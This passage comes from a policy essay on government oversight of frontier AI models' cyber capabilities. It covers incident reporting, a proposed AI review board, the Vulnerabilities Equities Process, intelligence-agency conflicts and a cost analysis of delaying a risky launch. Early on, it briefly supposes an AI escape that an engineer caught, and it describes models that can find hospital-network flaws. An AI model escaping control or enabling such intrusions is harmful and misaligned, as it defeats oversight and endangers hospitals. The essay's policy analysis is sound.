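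A third body, NASA, handles near misses. Since 1976, pilots have sent it confidential reports of their own mistakes, and it has no power over their licences. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The FAA gives up some punishments to learn about dangers it would otherwise never hear of.

AI developers have the same kinds of information. A subpoena works for an incident that is already public or a legally required test, but it is nearly useless for an escape that one engineer noticed and stopped, because no outsider knows what to ask for. Developers should therefore be able to report such events to a body that cannot delay their next launch. Unlike a plane crash, which is over when the investigators arrive, a break-in may still be going on, and Greene thinks a review should not start until it is contained.

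Of the two bills in Congress, Markey's would create an independent board. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced on 17 November, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. CISA could supply technical staff from the first day, but companies would have the same reason to be suspicious of this board as they had with the old one. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers are also proposing closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. That coordination would suffer if the providers expected an investigation to follow.

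Greene proposes giving the board a limited power to compel cooperation, with outside approval required each time. This is a sound idea. Greene also suggests basing the board's staff in the Office of the National Cyber Director, but that would move the board closer to the White House and into an office that has just lost its director.

### Flaws that an intelligence service might keep

A capable model may find hundreds of unknown software flaws while officials are testing it. If a signals intelligence agency such as the NSA runs the tests, it could report a flaw to the software's maker so that everyone gets a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a hostile government's computers.

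The United States has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government published its charter in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA attack tools, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts. It works in five steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends a secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation.
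2. The secretariat informs the other agencies on a review board, which include Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and the State Department. They have five business days to say whether the flaw concerns them.
3. The agencies compare the likely harm if somebody else finds the flaw with its value for intelligence, police work or military operations.
4. If they disagree, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
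5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally informs the manufacturer within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing security flaws the default, unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. The NSA handles the administrative work as the process's secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, but it also has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret. The policy also allows agreements with private or foreign partners to restrict what the government discloses, so a confidentiality clause in a developer's testing agreement could keep some flaws out of the normal process.

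Capable AI models can make a secret software flaw less useful to the agency that keeps it and more dangerous to the agency's own country. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover only about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, so an agency that kept one could usually expect it to stay secret. If a rival's model finds the same flaw within months, the agency gets much less use from it while hospitals in its own country remain exposed. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects the same trend to reduce the number of flaws that governments can use.

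CSIS therefore recommends that the government not keep secret any flaw it discovers in a pre-release review. Intelligence officials could object that some of these flaws would help them monitor the groups that attack hospitals. They would lose some of that access, but they could not count on a flaw found in a 30-day test staying secret, because any other user of the model may find it too. The recommendation does leave a gap, because the NSA could wait until the review was over, run the same model again and keep secret any flaws it found. A better rule would cover any flaw that a commercially available model can find, regardless of when the agency finds it.

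The volume of flaws is also a problem. In 2023, the first year with public figures, the US government disclosed 39 flaws through the process. The CyberWire reports that one Firefox update fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had helped identify. Many of those were presumably minor, but a board that discusses flaws one by one could not keep up with several such lists. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in flaws makes changes to the process necessary. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and defended the older version of the process.

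Disclosure also requires a recipient. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts consider the official promises about Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse, overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Britain has the same conflict inside one organisation, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. GCHQ's procedure, published in 2018, also favours disclosing flaws by default, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees it. The chair is therefore responsible for defence but works for the service that would like to use the flaws. A developer worried about this has a good reason to prefer AISI, which has no hacking mission, as long as AISI controls who else sees the results.

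### Other harms, and political control

A cybersecurity agency can judge whether a model can break into networks, but it has no special ability to judge whether the model could help someone build a pathogen or would manipulate a lonely teenager. CSIS's list of dangerous skills includes biological and nuclear weapons, and the government needs different experts for those.

This objection applies more strongly to an agency that approves releases than to one that only tests models. Readers of a hacking test published by CISA know what it covers, but if CISA clears a model for release, many people will assume that the model is safe in general, and its developer will encourage them to. The agency could limit itself to a signed opinion on cyber risk, but the body that combined it with opinions on biology and other subjects would then be the gatekeeper.

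Political control of an agency affects every role it might have. Mehta warns that a government coordinator could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, press them to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those out of favour. Mehta's proposed safeguards include legal limits on the use of reported data, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, judicial review, and an expiry date that forces lawmakers to renew the system.

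In spring 2026, the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the company's Mythos model. If the NSA had then published a warning about the model, or praised it, outsiders could not have known whether the agency was responding to its tests of the model or to the dispute, even if its analysts had been completely honest.

A warning that officials quietly drop is harder to detect than a biased one, because nobody protests about it as a developer named in a public warning would. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing, within a fixed time, the version of every model it tests, the date, and whether it has recommended any action. Gaps in the list would then be visible, and officials who wanted to hide a result would have to break a rule instead of doing nothing.

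Independence protects a review board only partly. Fixed terms and a balance of parties would have made the old board harder to dismiss, but a board also stops working if the president appoints nobody or Congress provides no money. An investigator that depends on one political decision a year is still safer than one that depends on a department's day-to-day support.

### Sixty per cent, two weeks before launch

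Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in two weeks. Based on a new test, the testers are 60% confident that the model can break into typical hospital networks, which no public model can do.

If the agency can only advise, the developer runs the test and may keep the result to itself. If the developer does alert the agency, officials can tell hospitals to disconnect what they can and patch quickly, but the launch goes ahead. Hospitals bear nearly all the harm from an error. If the model turns out to be harmless, they have paid for overtime and perhaps caused an outage by patching in a hurry. Senator Mark Warner blamed that kind of haste for the outages of November 2026, although the explanations from Microsoft, the aviation authority and the NSA did not all fit his account. If the danger is real and the developer stayed silent, hospitals learn of it when they are attacked.

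A tester with access can use the first week to repeat the test on several simulated hospitals, with people defending them. It can also give hospitals a specific warning and ask the developer to block hacking requests, though the developer may still refuse and launch on time. Taxpayers pay for the extra work.

The investigator's additional power has no direct use before the launch. It may still influence the developer's managers, who know that a board could one day ask to see the document with "60%" on it, but it might also lead them to write fewer documents. If no attack happens, this role imposes almost no burden. If attackers use the model, the first hospitals attacked suffer the damage and the others benefit from the board's findings.

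A gatekeeper can delay the model's release. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost the developer and its customers $60 million and, if the danger is real, save hospitals $200 million by giving them time to protect themselves. At 60% confidence that the danger is real, the expected saving is 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million, which exceeds the cost. With these figures, the delay would be worth it at any confidence above 30%.

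The result changes if an open-weight model with the same skill appears after ten days, because the delay then gives hospitals only a third of the head start. If the saving shrinks in proportion, its expected value is about $40 million, which is less than the delay costs.

Repeating the test first is even better. If a second test could settle the question within the two weeks, the gatekeeper would delay only a dangerous model. The expected net gain would rise from $60 million to 0.6 × ($200 million − $60 million), or $84 million. Real tests are less decisive, but even a gatekeeper should start by testing.

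| Role | What the agency can do before launch | Who pays if the model is harmless | Who pays if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Warn hospitals, if the developer tells it | Hospitals that acted on the warning | Hospitals, especially if the developer stayed silent |
| Tester | Repeat the test, give a specific warning and ask for safeguards | Taxpayers, and hospitals that acted | Hospitals that could not prepare in two weeks |
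| Investigator | The same, with the prospect of a later inquiry | The same | The first victims, while others learn from the findings |
| Gatekeeper | Delay the launch | The developer and its customers, including defenders abroad | Mostly the developer and its customers, if hospitals use the time |

The power to delay a release shifts the burden of uncertainty from hospitals to the developer, which seems fair because the developer chose to build the model and will earn money from it. It is less fair to a small company that cannot survive a month without sales, or to a British hospital that wanted the model for its own defence and had no say in the decision. A delay could end automatically after 30 days unless the agency published new evidence, and a court could review the delay in the meantime. The government could also compensate a developer if a second test cleared its model, as it compensated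 the cranberry growers after 1959, but officials would then have a financial reason not to admit that the first test was wrong.
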